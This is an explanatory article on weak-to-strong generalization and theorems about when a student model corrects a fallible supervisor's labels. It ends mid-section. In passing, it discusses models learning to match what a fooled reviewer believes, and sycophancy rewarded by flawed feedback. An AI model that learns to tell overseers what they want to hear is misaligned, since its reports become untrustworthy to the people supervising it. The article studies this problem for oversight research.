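# Why a locally consistent student can still learn the wrong concept

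## Learning from a supervisor who is sometimes wrong

Supervised learning means training a model on examples labeled with answers. These answers often come from a source that makes mistakes, such as a hurried annotator, a crude keyword rule, or a smaller model. Textbooks usually assume the answers are right, and the branch of machine learning that studies what happens when they may be wrong is called weak supervision. Practitioners have noticed that, oddly, a model trained this way is sometimes more accurate than the labels it learned from.

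The effect matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers train today's assistants largely on human judgements of their answers, but Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that if a system writes a million lines of complicated code, no human can reliably judge whether the code is safe to run or follows the instructions. If a model could end up better than the judgements it learned from, unreliable judges might be good enough. Whether developers can count on this depends on why the effect occurs. One possible explanation, from a family of theorems, is that a model that answers similar inputs alike has trouble reproducing scattered mistakes. But a model can answer similar inputs alike while tracking something other than the truth.

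### A reviewer and a stack of programs

Suppose a company employs a reviewer to check whether short programs do what the programmer described in the comments, the plain-language notes beside the code. The company trains a large language model on some of the reviewer's answers, hoping to automate the job.

The reviewer is the supervisor and the model is the student. An input x is one program together with its comments. The true answer y(x) is what the company wants the student to report, so y is the intended concept. The reviewer's answer ỹ(x) is a pseudolabel, meaning that it serves as a label in training but may differ from y(x). The error rate α is the share of inputs on which the two differ. After training, the student computes its own function f(x). If f is wrong on a smaller share of the labelled programs than ỹ is, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) call this pseudolabel correction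 in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

Some of the reviewer's mistakes are slips, such as skipping a line and approving a program they would have rejected on a second look.

Other mistakes are caused by something in the program itself. Suppose the programmer promises, in a comment at the top, a sorted list without duplicates. The code deletes every item that equals the one just before it and then sorts, which is the wrong order. In the list 3, 1, 3, no equal items are next to each other, so the code deletes nothing and returns 1, 3, 3. But the programmer has written a second comment above the deletion step, "the list is already sorted here", and the reviewer believes it. The step would work on a sorted list, so the reviewer approves the program and would approve it again if asked to review it a second time.

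A second rule therefore also fits most of the pseudolabels. This rule, h(x), is "the reviewer would believe that the program is correct", meaning the verdict the reviewer would settle on if they made no slips. It is an unintended concept because it differs from y wherever a comment fools the reviewer.

Suppose a reviewer labels 1,000 programs, is fooled by misleading comments on 80, and slips on 40 of the others. The error rate α is then 12%. A student that reports y contradicts 120 of the labels it learned from, while a student that reports h contradicts only 40. Both rules fit most of the labels, but h fits them better, and training rewards fit. The student that reports h is also wrong about fewer programs than the labels were, 80 instead of 120. It has corrected the reviewer's slips but kept the errors caused by misleading comments, and this counts as pseudolabel correction. An improvement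 over the labels therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether the student has learned y or h.

A lot of theory about noisy labels treats labelling mistakes as random, so it can't capture this distinction. Lang and colleagues object that when a rule or a weaker model supplies the labels, some inputs get the wrong label every time. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear, as an example of the result. Flawed feedback rewards a simple but undesirable rule across a large part of the training data.

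### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, wanted to study how humans might supervise systems more capable than themselves, which was hard to do in 2023 for want of such systems. They used a stand-in. A small model took the place of the human and a large model took the place of the superhuman system. All their models were pretrained language models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in training compute. (The "GPT-2-level" supervisor that figures in their results is a small member of that family, not GPT-2 itself.)

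For the language tasks they took 22 public datasets, on subjects such as commonsense reasoning, ethics and sentiment, and turned each into yes-or-no questions. They then made the pseudolabels as follows:

1. They split each dataset in half, keeping items that shared a question or a premise on the same side.
2. On the first half they fine-tuned the small model with the true answers. Fine-tuning means continuing the training of an already pretrained model on one particular task.
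3. They ran the small model on the second half and recorded its predictions, as probabilities rather than bare verdicts.
4. They fine-tuned the large model on those predictions, without showing it the true answers.

For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct answers to estimate the best it could do, and called this estimate the strong ceiling.

The score they used is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

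PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

Suppose the small model gets 70% of the test questions right, the large model gets 90% after training on true answers, and the student gets 80% after training on the small model's labels. The student has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap between the two models, so its PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as the large model trained on true answers.

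Computing this score requires true answers, which Burns and colleagues had but a company with only a fallible reviewer does not. The score is also an average. In the same example, a PGR of 0.8 puts the student at 86%, four points below the ceiling, whether those four points are lost at random or entirely on programs with misleading comments.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting that Burns and colleagues tried. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their supervisors, but recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. On reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This result is discouraging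 because reward modelling is the only one of the three tasks that developers use directly in training assistants.

Ordinary training pulls the student's answer towards the pseudolabel. Adding a "confidence loss" changes the target to a blend of the pseudolabel and the student's own current answer, with the student's answer rounded to a firm yes or no. For the largest students, their own answers made up three quarters of the blend after the early part of training. A student that leans clearly against a pseudolabel can therefore keep its answer. In the language experiments, this change raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. The added term strengthens whatever answer the student already leans towards, which helps when the student leans towards y, but the formula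 does not include y.

The student is trained to match its supervisor's labels, mistakes included, yet it can still outperform the supervisor. Burns and colleagues suggest that this is because a large pretrained model already has good internal representations of such tasks, so the labels only have to bring out an ability rather than teach it. But they note that with unlimited data, plain training on the pseudolabels should still lead the student to copy its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove something similar for linear regression, a far simpler kind of model. They show that when student and supervisor use the same features and the same training rule, the student does better only if the number of pseudolabels lies in an intermediate range. With too few it lacks signal, and with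 too many it learns the supervisor's noise.

What a student learns from an imperfect supervisor depends on what the student can represent, as well as on how much data it gets. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) analyse linear students and find that the student inherits the supervisor's errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest. Extending this to large language models is speculative, but it is a concern because a model pretrained on a great deal of human writing may be able to represent what would fool a human reviewer. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up captures this only in part, because their large models were not pretrained to predict the mistakes of small ones.

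Scores have risen a good deal since 2023. Two researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set a team of AI agents to search for better methods and got 0.97 on the same dataset. The best of these methods scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), but a trial of one method on the production model Claude Sonnet 4 gave no gain beyond noise. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) discard pseudolabels that an auxiliary network scores as unreliable. Their results come close to those of training on true answers, though they need true answers from some other dataset to train the network.

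### Neighbours and consistency

A student trained by a supervisor who is sometimes wrong may correct the errors or copy them. Lang and colleagues give the example of sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable, where the supervisor is a pair of rules: a text containing "incredible" is favourable, and a text containing "horrible" is unfavourable. A student that only weighs individual words can reproduce every label, right or wrong, by putting all its weight on those two. A student built on a pretrained representation of whole sentences does better than the rules. One difference between the students is that if someone replaces "incredible" with "marvellous", the first has no basis for classifying the text.

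Programs can be reworded too, by renaming variables, rephrasing a comment without changing its meaning, or swapping two lines whose order makes no difference. The new input should get the same answer as the old one. The neighbourhood of an input is the set of inputs that count as similar to it. Lang and colleagues leave the choice of neighbourhood open, but for text they suggest all the fluent paraphrases of a passage, and more generally all inputs within some distance of each other in a model's internal representation. A student is locally consistent when it gives an input and its neighbours the same answer. Lang and colleagues use an average-case version, which only requires the student to give most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours. They call this property robustness in their theorems.

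Consistency can correct a supervisor's mistake. Suppose the reviewer misjudges one program but correctly judges ten renamed copies of it. A student that gives the same answer for all eleven must contradict either the one wrong label or the ten correct ones, and it fits the labels best by contradicting the wrong one. The correction theorems use this effect to bound the student's error.

Consistency is also practical because anyone can check it without knowing the true answers, by comparing the student's answers on a program and its renamed copy. Burns and colleagues list consistency among the properties that the desired generalization should have, for roughly this reason. In their one attempt to train for it directly, they had the student rephrase its inputs and penalised it for changing its answer, but saw no improvement on a selection of language tasks. They describe these side experiments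 as preliminary and not optimally tuned.

Local consistency spreads an answer across similar inputs, but it does not determine which concept the student learns. If we rename the variables in the program that deletes before it sorts, the program is still wrong, so y stays the same. The reviewer also still believes the false comment, so h stays the same. A student that reports y answers "incorrect" both times and a student that reports h answers "correct" both times, so comparing the answers reveals no inconsistency in either student. Even if a student must be locally consistent to correct its labels in the way the theorems describe, consistency is therefore not sufficient for learning y. Deleting the false comment could distinguish the two students, because the reviewer may well then spot the bug, which would change h but not y. But someone would have to decide that the programs with and without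 the comment are neighbours, and know which comments to delete.

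## How agreement between neighbouring inputs corrects wrong labels

If a student has to give the same answer for eleven copies of a program, and ten are labelled correctly and one wrongly, it will learn the correct answer. Real mistakes aren't so reliably surrounded by correct labels, so a guarantee needs assumptions about how many correctly labelled neighbours the supervisor's mistakes have, how often the student may be inconsistent, and what happens where neighbouring inputs have different true answers. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem of this kind for self-training, where a model learns from an earlier model's pseudolabels and is penalised for inconsistent answers. Lang and colleagues proved a related theorem for weak supervision, with weaker assumptions about both the student and the data.

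### Neighbourhoods, robustness, separation and expansion

Lang and colleagues write N(x) for the neighbourhood of an input x. They require only that being a neighbour is symmetric, so if program A is a neighbour of program B, then B is also a neighbour of A. The neighbourhood of a set contains all the neighbours of its members. Wei and colleagues first fix the transformations that an input may undergo, such as small shifts or the edits that engineers use to enlarge a training set. They then count two inputs as neighbours if these transformations can turn both into the same third input. Two programs that differ only in their variable names are neighbours in this sense, because renaming the variables in both can produce the same third program.

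Let r(f, x) be the probability that the student f gives a randomly drawn neighbour of x a different answer from the one it gives x. The student is η-robust at x if r(f, x) ≤ η. For example, if a program has twenty equally likely neighbours and the student changes its answer on one of them, r = 0.05 and the student is 0.05-robust at that program. When η = 0, every neighbour must get the same answer as x. Researchers call this adversarial robustness because an adversary who searched the whole neighbourhood would find no input that changes the student's answer.

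Average-case robustness only requires the mean of r(f, x) over all inputs to be at most some number γ. Markov's inequality then limits the share of inputs at which the student isn't η-robust to at most γ/η. For example, if the student changes its answer on 1% of input-neighbour pairs, at most 10% of inputs can have r above 0.1.

Separation concerns the true answers, not the student's. Renaming variables rarely changes whether a program is correct, but a new name can collide with one already in use and break the code. Wei and colleagues use μ for an upper limit on the share of inputs whose true answer changes under at least one permitted transformation. If 5 in every 1,000 programs break under at least one permitted renaming, and no renaming repairs a broken program, μ can be 0.5%.

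The theorems rely on a property called expansion. In Wei and colleagues' version, a true class (all inputs with the same true answer) satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every subset V whose share of the class is at most a has a neighbourhood whose share is at least c times V's, with that requirement capped at the whole class. For example, in a class of 1,000 correct programs with a = 0.12 and c = 5, every choice of 20 programs must have a neighbourhood of at least 100, counting the 20 themselves. A group of 20 programs with no neighbours outside the group would violate the condition.

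In high dimensions, even tiny neighbourhoods can satisfy this requirement. Wei and colleagues consider a class that forms a round Gaussian cloud, scaled so that a typical point lies at distance 1 from the centre. In 10,000 dimensions, two random members of the class are about 1.4 apart. If a transformation can move a point by at most 0.015, every set that holds up to 16% of the class still has a neighbourhood at least six times its size, because nearly the whole cloud lies very close to the edge of any sizeable set.

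### Fitting the labels while staying consistent

Three quantities describe a student in the first theorem. Err(f) is the share of inputs on which it is wrong, D(f) is the share on which it disagrees with the pseudolabels, and R(f) is its inconsistency rate, here the share of inputs for which at least one permitted transformation changes its answer. Nobody without the true answers can compute Err(f), but D(f) and R(f) don't involve them. Wei and colleagues study the student that minimises

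(c + 1)/(c − 1) × D(f) + 2c/(c − 1) × R(f) − α

The first term rewards fitting the labels and the second penalizes inconsistency. The label error α is the same for every student, so subtracting it doesn't change which student minimizes the expression. The paper subtracts it to make the expression an upper bound on Err(f) for every possible student, and proves this bound as a lemma.

The lemma requires the supervisor to mislabel less than a third of each true class. It also requires every class to expand by a factor above 3 for all sets up to size ā, where ā is the supervisor's error rate in the worst class. The c in the formulas is the smaller of this expansion factor and 1/ā.

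The theorem follows in a few lines. Consider a student that reports y. It disagrees with the labels on exactly a share α of inputs, and it is inconsistent on at most a share μ. Its expression therefore comes to at most 2/(c − 1) × α + 2c/(c − 1) × μ. The student that minimises the expression can't score higher than that, and by the lemma its error is no larger than its score. So for the minimising student

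Err(f) ≤ 2/(c − 1) × α + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

For the code reviewer, suppose that α is 12% in each class, c is 5 and μ is 0.5%. The bound is then 6% + 1.25%, or 7.25%, well below the labels' error rate of 12%.

It is worth asking why the student doesn't just copy the reviewer, which would bring D(f) down to zero. The lemma holds for the copying student too. Its error is 12%, so its score must be at least 12%, and with D(f) at zero the whole score has to come from inconsistency. Solving for R(f) gives at least 9.6%. In other words, if the data expands as assumed, the reviewer's own verdicts must change under rewording for almost one program in ten. Copying then costs more than telling the truth. (A reviewer whose mistakes survived every rewording would not satisfy the assumption in the first place.)

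The theorem requires c > 3 because at c = 3 the factor 2/(c − 1) equals 1 and the bound is no better than the labels. Since c can't exceed 1/ā, this requirement also means that mislabelling must stay below one third. The cap on c also means that greater expansion can't improve the bound indefinitely. With 12% of labels wrong in each class, c is at most about 8.3, so the first term of the bound can't fall below about 3.3%.

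The core of the proof is a counting argument. Wei and colleagues sketch it for a student that is always consistent and disagrees with the labels on a share α of inputs, which is also the share of labels that are wrong. The steps below use α = 12% and c = 5.

1. Let V be the set of wrongly labelled programs on which the student is wrong too, so that it has kept the reviewer's mistake. Suppose V makes up 4% of all programs.
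2. By expansion, the neighbours of V that share its true answers make up at least 5 × 4% = 20% of all programs. Only 12% of programs have wrong labels, so at least 8% of all programs are correctly labelled neighbours of V.
3. The student is consistent, so it gives those neighbours the same wrong answers as it gives V. Their labels are right, so it disagrees with the labels on this 8%.
4. The reviewer also mislabelled another 8% of programs, on which the student is right. It disagrees with those labels as well.
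5. The student therefore disagrees with the labels on at least 16% of programs. But it was supposed to disagree on 12%, so V can't be as large as 4%.

The same contradiction appears whenever V makes up more than α/(c − 1) of the programs, which is 3% here. If the student kept more mistakes than that, it would disagree with so many correct labels that it would fit the given labels worse than the true labels do. The student may also have made new mistakes on correctly labelled programs, but these can't outnumber the mistakes it kept, or it would again disagree with too many labels. Each kind of mistake therefore affects at most 3% of the programs, and the total of 6% is the first term of the bound. The full proof sets aside the inputs where the student is inconsistent, runs a similar count on the rest, and adds a term to the bound for the inputs it set aside.

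Unlike the eleven copies that vote, hardly any two examples in a realistic training set are neighbours. In the Gaussian example, training points lie about 1.4 apart, while neighbours are at most 0.03 apart. Expansion is a property of the whole distribution of possible inputs, and the correctly labelled neighbours that outvote a mistake are mostly inputs that nobody labelled or looked at, so the student has to be consistent on those too. Wei and colleagues use existing results on how neural networks generalise to extend consistency from the training data to unseen inputs. This works with a manageable number of examples if the network can separate the true classes by a wide margin.

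They also checked whether expansion is plausible for images. They used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, because they could search all its possible outputs. For typical misclassified pictures, they found correctly classified neighbours among these outputs. The nearest ones among 100,000 generated training pictures were much further away. This is encouraging, but typical cases don't show that every set of mistakes expands by a factor above 3.

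### Asking less of the data

Lang and colleagues analyse each true class separately, so they can give different guarantees for, say, correct and incorrect programs. Within a class, they divide the labelled inputs into a good set, where the pseudolabel is right, and a bad set, where it is wrong. Here α is the error rate within the class, which they assume is below one half. D(f), R(f) and Err(f) are also measured as fractions of the class.

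Their notion of expansion links two sets, A and B. Data satisfies (c, q)-expansion from B to A if, for every subset U that makes up more than a share q of B, the share of A covered by U's neighbourhood is more than c times U's share of B. For example, let B be the correctly labelled programs in a class and A the wrongly labelled ones. If U contains 80% of B, and 60% of the programs in A have a neighbour in U, the ratio of the two shares is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. The condition must hold for every U that makes up more than a share q of B, so c can be no larger than the smallest ratio among them.

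A crossing pair is two neighbours with the same true answer, one labelled correctly and the other wrongly. Wei and colleagues follow these pairs from the mistakes to the correct labels and show that any mistakes the student kept would spread. For their correction theorem, Lang and colleagues follow them from the correct labels to the mistakes and show that correct answers spread.

The theorem also drops the requirement that every subset must expand. For a given student f, the only set that matters is the set of correctly labelled inputs at which f is both right and robust. So the theorem requires expansion only of the sets produced in this way by students in the class under consideration, for instance all linear classifiers on top of a fixed representation. Some group of 20 programs may well have no neighbours in the bad set, but this does no harm if no student in the class could be right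 on those 20 and wrong or inconsistent on the rest. A simple class of students also produces a limited variety of sets, so researchers can in principle estimate c from a finite sample.

In the version of May 2024, the correction theorem has two conditions besides expansion. The threshold q must be below ¾(1 − 2α), and the share of inputs at which the student either disagrees with the label or isn't robust must be at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4. Then, within the class,

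Err(f) ≤ D(f) + α(1 − 1.5c) + 2α/(1 − 2α) × R(f)

where R(f) is now the share of inputs at which the student isn't robust. With no assumptions at all, the best available bound is D(f) + α, since the student can be wrong only where it disagrees with the label or where the label is wrong. Expansion multiplies α by 1 − 1.5c, which is negative once c exceeds two thirds.

The reason is easiest to see for yes-or-no questions and a perfectly consistent student. Let b be the share of inputs whose wrong label the student overturns. Its disagreements with the labels consist of these corrections plus its new mistakes, so it has made new mistakes on D(f) − b of the inputs. It has also kept α − b of the old ones. Adding the two gives

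Err(f) = D(f) + α − 2b

Each wrong label that the student corrects counts twice in the student's favour, because the disagreement isn't a mistake and the student doesn't repeat the label's error. The student is therefore more accurate than its labels exactly when more than half of its disagreements with them are corrections.

Expansion gives a lower bound on b. Suppose the student is right on a share p of the good set. The neighbourhood of those inputs then covers more than c × p of the bad set. The student gives the same answer for both inputs in each crossing pair, and their true answer is also the same, so the student is right on the wrongly labelled input too. Hence b is at least α × c × p, and the error is at most D(f) + α(1 − 2cp). The condition on disagreement ensures that p is at least ¾, so 2cp is at least 1.5c, the term in the theorem.

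In the most favourable case, c is 1, small sets expand as well as large ones, and the student is perfectly consistent. A tighter version of the theorem then gives Err(f) ≤ (D(f) − α)/(1 − 2α), so a student that disagrees with exactly a share α of the labels makes no errors. Lang and colleagues show that this recovers a result Blum and Mitchell proved in 1998 for co-training, where each input has two parts, such as the words on a web page and the links that point to it. The supervisor uses one part and the student the other, and the two parts are statistically independent given the true answer. The supervisor's mistakes therefore act as random noise in the student's training labels. Expansion with c below 1 covers intermediate cases, where the student's input contains some of the information that misled the supervisor.

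### Students that are consistent only on average

Under the definition used so far, a student is non-robust at an input if it gives even one neighbour a different answer. Ordinary language models probably fail that test at many inputs, since a long enough search usually finds a phrasing that changes the answer. Lang and colleagues also point out that students correct their labels in practice without adversarial training, so a theorem that needs adversarial robustness can't explain the correction. They therefore extend the result to students with average-case robustness.

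Relaxing the condition on the student requires a stricter one on the data. Suppose 100 equally likely pairs connect a set U of correctly labelled programs to its only neighbours, ten wrongly labelled programs. One of the ten appears in 91 of the pairs, and the other nine appear in one pair each. The neighbourhood of U covers all ten mistakes, but a student can keep nine of them by giving the two programs in a pair different answers in just nine of the 100 pairs, the ones that connect those mistakes to U.

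Robust expansion rules this out by measuring the neighbourhood of U as the smallest set of neighbours that accounts for a share 1 − η of the pairs, weighted by probability. In the example with η = 0.1, that set is one program out of ten. Lang and colleagues prove that their theorem holds unchanged if this smaller neighbourhood replaces the ordinary one and R(f) becomes the share of inputs at which the student isn't η-robust.

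By Markov's inequality, R(f) is then at most γ/η. If a student changes its answer on 1% of pairs, R(f) is at most 10% when η is 0.1 and at most 50% when η is 0.02. A larger η makes this upper bound smaller but requires more of the data. When η is 0.1, the data must still expand after the most important tenth of the links are removed. The theorem doesn't determine the best η.

### The film reviews

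Lang and colleagues tried to measure all of this on IMDb film reviews. Their supervisor is the keyword rule from the first section, which labels a review by whichever of "incredible" and "horrible" occurs more often and leaves ties unlabelled. It labels only 6% of the training set, or about 1,500 of 25,000 reviews. The student is a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a passage into a list of numbers. A review's neighbours are its paraphrases.

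Measuring expansion requires crossing pairs, but a collection of real reviews contains hardly any, so the researchers generated them. One of their examples starts with an unfavourable review that calls watching the film "an incredible burden", which the rule labels as favourable. A paraphrasing model first rewrites the review without either of the rule's keywords, "incredible" and "horrible". GPT-4 then rewrites it again to include "horrible", producing a neighbour that the rule labels correctly. The measurement also requires true labels, because they are used to train a classifier that filters out rewrites that seem to have changed the verdict.

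They then trained the student five times on random subsets of the labelled reviews. For each trained student, U is the set of correctly labelled reviews that it classifies correctly. They divided the share of wrongly labelled reviews whose manufactured partner is in U by the share of correctly labelled reviews that are in U, and took the smallest of the five ratios as their estimate of c. The true c could be lower, because an exact search for the worst possible set is computationally infeasible and five students are a small sample of all the students that the theorem covers.

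| | Unfavourable reviews (class 0) | Favourable reviews (class 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion c | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Label error α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Disagreement with labels D(f), worst of five runs | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's error, worst of five runs | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The bounds come from the tighter version of the theorem, which appears in the paper's appendix as Theorem B.1:

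Err(f) ≤ [D(f) − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′α × R(f)] ÷ (1 − 2c′α), with c′ = c ÷ (1 − α + cα)

Lang and colleagues leave out the R(f) term, as though the student were perfectly robust. For unfavourable reviews, c′ is then 0.862, the numerator is 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.725, or 0.040, and the denominator is 0.810, so the bound is 0.05. For favourable reviews, c′ is 0.596, the numerator is 0.227, and the denominator is 0.607, so the bound is 0.37.

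Among unfavourable reviews, the student disagrees with 12 labels in every 100, and the measured expansion implies that at least 9 of those disagreements are corrections. That is more than half, so by the rule about disagreements the student must be more accurate than its labels. Among favourable reviews, it disagrees with 29 labels in every 100, and expansion guarantees only about 12 corrections. That is less than half, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement, and in the worst run the student was slightly less accurate than the labels.

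"No correction" for favourable reviews refers to that worst run. Averaged over the five runs, the student classified 69.1% of the labelled favourable reviews correctly, against 67.1% for the rule. The standard deviation between runs was 4.6 points, so it is hard to say whether this small gain reflects any correction. In any case, an upper bound above the label error can't predict failure. The result for unfavourable reviews is much clearer, with an average of 95.5% against 89.5%.

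Leaving out R(f) is a more serious simplification, because consistency is supposed to drive the effect. It may not matter much for unfavourable reviews, though. Each percentage point of non-robust inputs adds about 0.23 points to the bound, so the bound would stay below the label error of 11% until roughly a quarter of the inputs were non-robust. Whether this student is within that limit is unknown. If it is consistent only on average, the bound requires the value of c for robust expansion, but the experiment measured c for ordinary expansion.

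The student from the first section that only weighs individual words lacks this consistency, and it was exactly as accurate as the rule on labelled reviews, at 89.5% for unfavourable ones and 67.1% for favourable ones. If only the two keywords have any weight, it calls the "incredible burden" review favourable and its "horrible burden" paraphrase unfavourable, and it gives the two reviews in every crossing pair that the researchers built different labels. Over the whole test set, where most reviews contain neither keyword, it was right 50.1% of the time, no better than chance, while the SentenceBERT student was right 81.8% of the time. A companion theorem extends the argument to reviews without a keyword, which the rule leaves unlabelled, through their labelled neighbours. It bounds the error on these at 0.37 for unfavourable reviews and 0.33 for favourable ones, and the worst errors in the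 experiment were 0.16 and 0.29.

Lang and colleagues restate a more general form of the older theorem in their own terms, in which expansion from the bad set to the good set must exceed α/(1 − α). On the same data, the measured expansion for unfavourable reviews is 0.17 against a threshold of 0.12, so this condition holds. For favourable reviews it is 0.32 against 0.49, so the older theorem doesn't apply. The newer one does, but its bound is too weak to be useful. The newer theorem is also more practical because its bound holds for any student that meets its conditions, however it was trained. The objective that Wei and colleagues minimise contains c in its weights, so whoever trains the student would need to know the expansion in advance.

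### Where crossing pairs come from

Paraphrases that swap one keyword for another are a rather specific source of crossing pairs. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) describes a more general one. It distinguishes easy patterns, which both supervisor and student can use, from hard patterns, which only the student can use. Some inputs contain both, and the paper calls the share of such inputs the overlap density.

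Suppose some programs contain a subtle logical fault and also fail a test whose result is printed at the bottom of the page. A reviewer who can't follow the logic still labels these programs correctly by reading the test result. From these labels, the student can learn to recognise the fault. The reviewer often mislabels programs that have the fault but no printed test result, and the student can now predict the correct label for them.

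Shin and colleagues turn this into a bound by assuming expansion from correctly labelled overlapping inputs to wrongly labelled inputs that have only the hard pattern. Let ε be the supervisor's error rate on inputs with only the hard pattern, and let D(f) and Err(f) refer to such inputs within one true class. Their result is

Err(f) ≤ D(f) + ε − 2cε × p

where p is 1 minus two shares of the correctly labelled overlapping inputs: those on which the student disagrees with the label and those at which it isn't robust. This has the same form as the bound for a perfectly consistent student above, with p again standing for how reliably the student gets the correctly labelled side of the crossing pairs right.

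One synthetic experiment varied the number of overlapping inputs. With very few, the student struggled to learn the hard pattern and could even get worse at the easy one. As the number grew, the student's accuracy rose steeply and approached that of a student trained on true labels, while the supervisor hardly improved. So a student can learn much more from one supervisor than from another with the same error rate. For example, one supervisor may mislabel a kind of program only when an extra clue is missing, while the other mislabels every program of some kind.

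### What the theorem assumes

The theorem of Lang and colleagues requires all of the following conditions to give a bound below the supervisor's error rate. The list also includes any differences from the older theorem.

- The student fits the pseudolabels reasonably well. In the tighter version, the share of inputs at which it disagrees with the label or isn't robust can be at most 1 − q − α.
- The student is consistent at most inputs, with respect to the same neighbourhoods that give the data its expansion. Consistency under renamed variables is no use if the crossing pairs consist of rephrased comments. (The theorem leaves open whether a less consistent student could correct its labels in some other way.)
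- More than half of the student's disagreements with the labels are corrections. Expansion has to be strong enough to guarantee this, and for the favourable film reviews it wasn't.
- In the data, the correctly labelled inputs that a possible student gets right have neighbours throughout much of the wrongly labelled set. Mistakes that have only other mistakes for neighbours pull c down, as would happen if every rewording of a program preserved the comment that fooled the reviewer.
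- Neighbours seldom differ in their true answer. Wei and colleagues charge for exceptions through μ. In the newer theorem they enter through R(f), because a student that is right on both sides of such a pair is inconsistent there.
- Both properties of the data hold for the whole distribution of inputs, including those that never appear in training.
- The labels are wrong on less than half of each true class, or less than a third in the older theorem. They can otherwise be wrong in any pattern that leaves enough crossing pairs, and the mistakes needn't be random or independent of each other.

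## In what sense consistency is necessary

The correction theorems assume that the student is consistent at most inputs. A very accurate student has to be consistent, but a student can be quite inconsistent and still be more accurate than its labels. Other proofs that students can outdo their supervisors don't involve neighbours.

### Why an accurate student has to be consistent

Suppose the company tests its student on 100 programs and a renamed copy of each. The student gives the two programs different answers in 30 of the 100 pairs. In two of the 100 pairs, the renaming broke the code, so the true answers differ and the student may be right about both programs. In at least 28 pairs, then, the student's answers differ but the true answers don't, so it must be wrong about at least one program in each. It therefore makes at least 28 mistakes on 200 programs, an error rate of at least 14%.

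The general argument is just as short. Let I(f) be the student's pairwise inconsistency rate, the share of input-neighbour pairs on which its answer changes, and let I(y) be the same rate for the true answers. Whenever the student's answer changes within a pair, the student is wrong about the input, or it is wrong about the neighbour, or the true answer changes too. So I(f) can't exceed the sum of the probabilities of these three events. The probability of a mistake on the input is Err(f). If neighbours have the same distribution as inputs, the probability of a mistake on the neighbour is also Err(f), and

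I(f) ≤ 2 × Err(f) + I(y)

Solving for the error gives Err(f) ≥ (I(f) − I(y))/2, which is (30% − 2%)/2 = 14% in the example.

The argument also works with the student and the truth swapped. A student that never changed its answer would be wrong about at least one program in each of the two broken pairs, so its error rate would be at least 1%. The most accurate student is exactly as consistent as the truth, which may be slightly inconsistent.

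The company can measure I(f) directly, but it also needs an upper limit on I(y). A renaming tool that avoids names already in use should keep I(y) close to zero. A high I(f) then proves that the student makes many mistakes, even if nobody can tell which answers are wrong.

The inequality concerns average-case robustness, since I(f) is the average of r(f, x) over all inputs. A student can be 99% accurate without being adversarially robust. Suppose every program comes in 100 versions that are all neighbours and have the same true answer, and the student is wrong about exactly one version of each program. Its error rate is 1%, and its answer changes on 2% of pairs, the most that the inequality allows. But every version has at least one neighbour that gets a different answer, so the student isn't adversarially robust on any of them.

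### How the choice of neighbours can break the inequality

The derivation fails if the neighbours don't have the same distribution as the inputs. Lang and colleagues define average-case robustness by drawing an input and then drawing one of its neighbours, in proportion to how common each neighbour is. This favours inputs that are neighbours of many others.

In an extreme case, suppose 100 equally likely programs have the same true answer. One is a bare-bones version that neighbours the other 99, which have no other neighbours. The student is wrong only about the bare-bones version. Every pair contains that program, so the student's answer changes on 100% of pairs. The inequality would put its error rate at 50% or more, but the actual rate is 1%. The inequality fails here because the bare-bones program accounts for 1% of the inputs but 99% of the sampled neighbours.

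One remedy is to draw whole pairs, weighting each pair by the product of its members' probabilities. Lang and colleagues use these weights to define robust expansion. Both members of a pair then have the same distribution, and the inequality holds, but its error term is measured under that distribution. In the example, the bare-bones program makes up half of all draws, so the error measured this way is 50%.

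Paraphrasing models can cause the same problem in practice, because they may write in a style that is rare among the original inputs. If a student is wrong about 2% of the original programs and 28% of the rewritten ones, its answer could change on 30% of pairs. Those changes reveal mistakes, but nearly all the mistakes are on rewritten programs, which no customer wrote. The company could instead rewrite every program twice, independently, and compare the student's answers on the two rewrites. The two rewrites have the same distribution, so the inequality gives a valid lower limit on the student's error on rewritten programs, though not on the originals.

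An inconsistency rate depends on how often the generator produces a suitable neighbour. Lang and colleagues didn't face this problem when they used GPT-4's rewrites to measure expansion, because expansion depends on whether such a neighbour exists, regardless of how often the generator produces it.

### A student can improve without being consistent

Suppose the supervisor labels 500 programs and a renamed copy of each. Each program and its copy have the same true answer. In 150 pairs, misleading comments lead the supervisor to label both programs incorrectly, since renaming doesn't change the comments. That is 300 wrong labels out of 1,000, or 30%.

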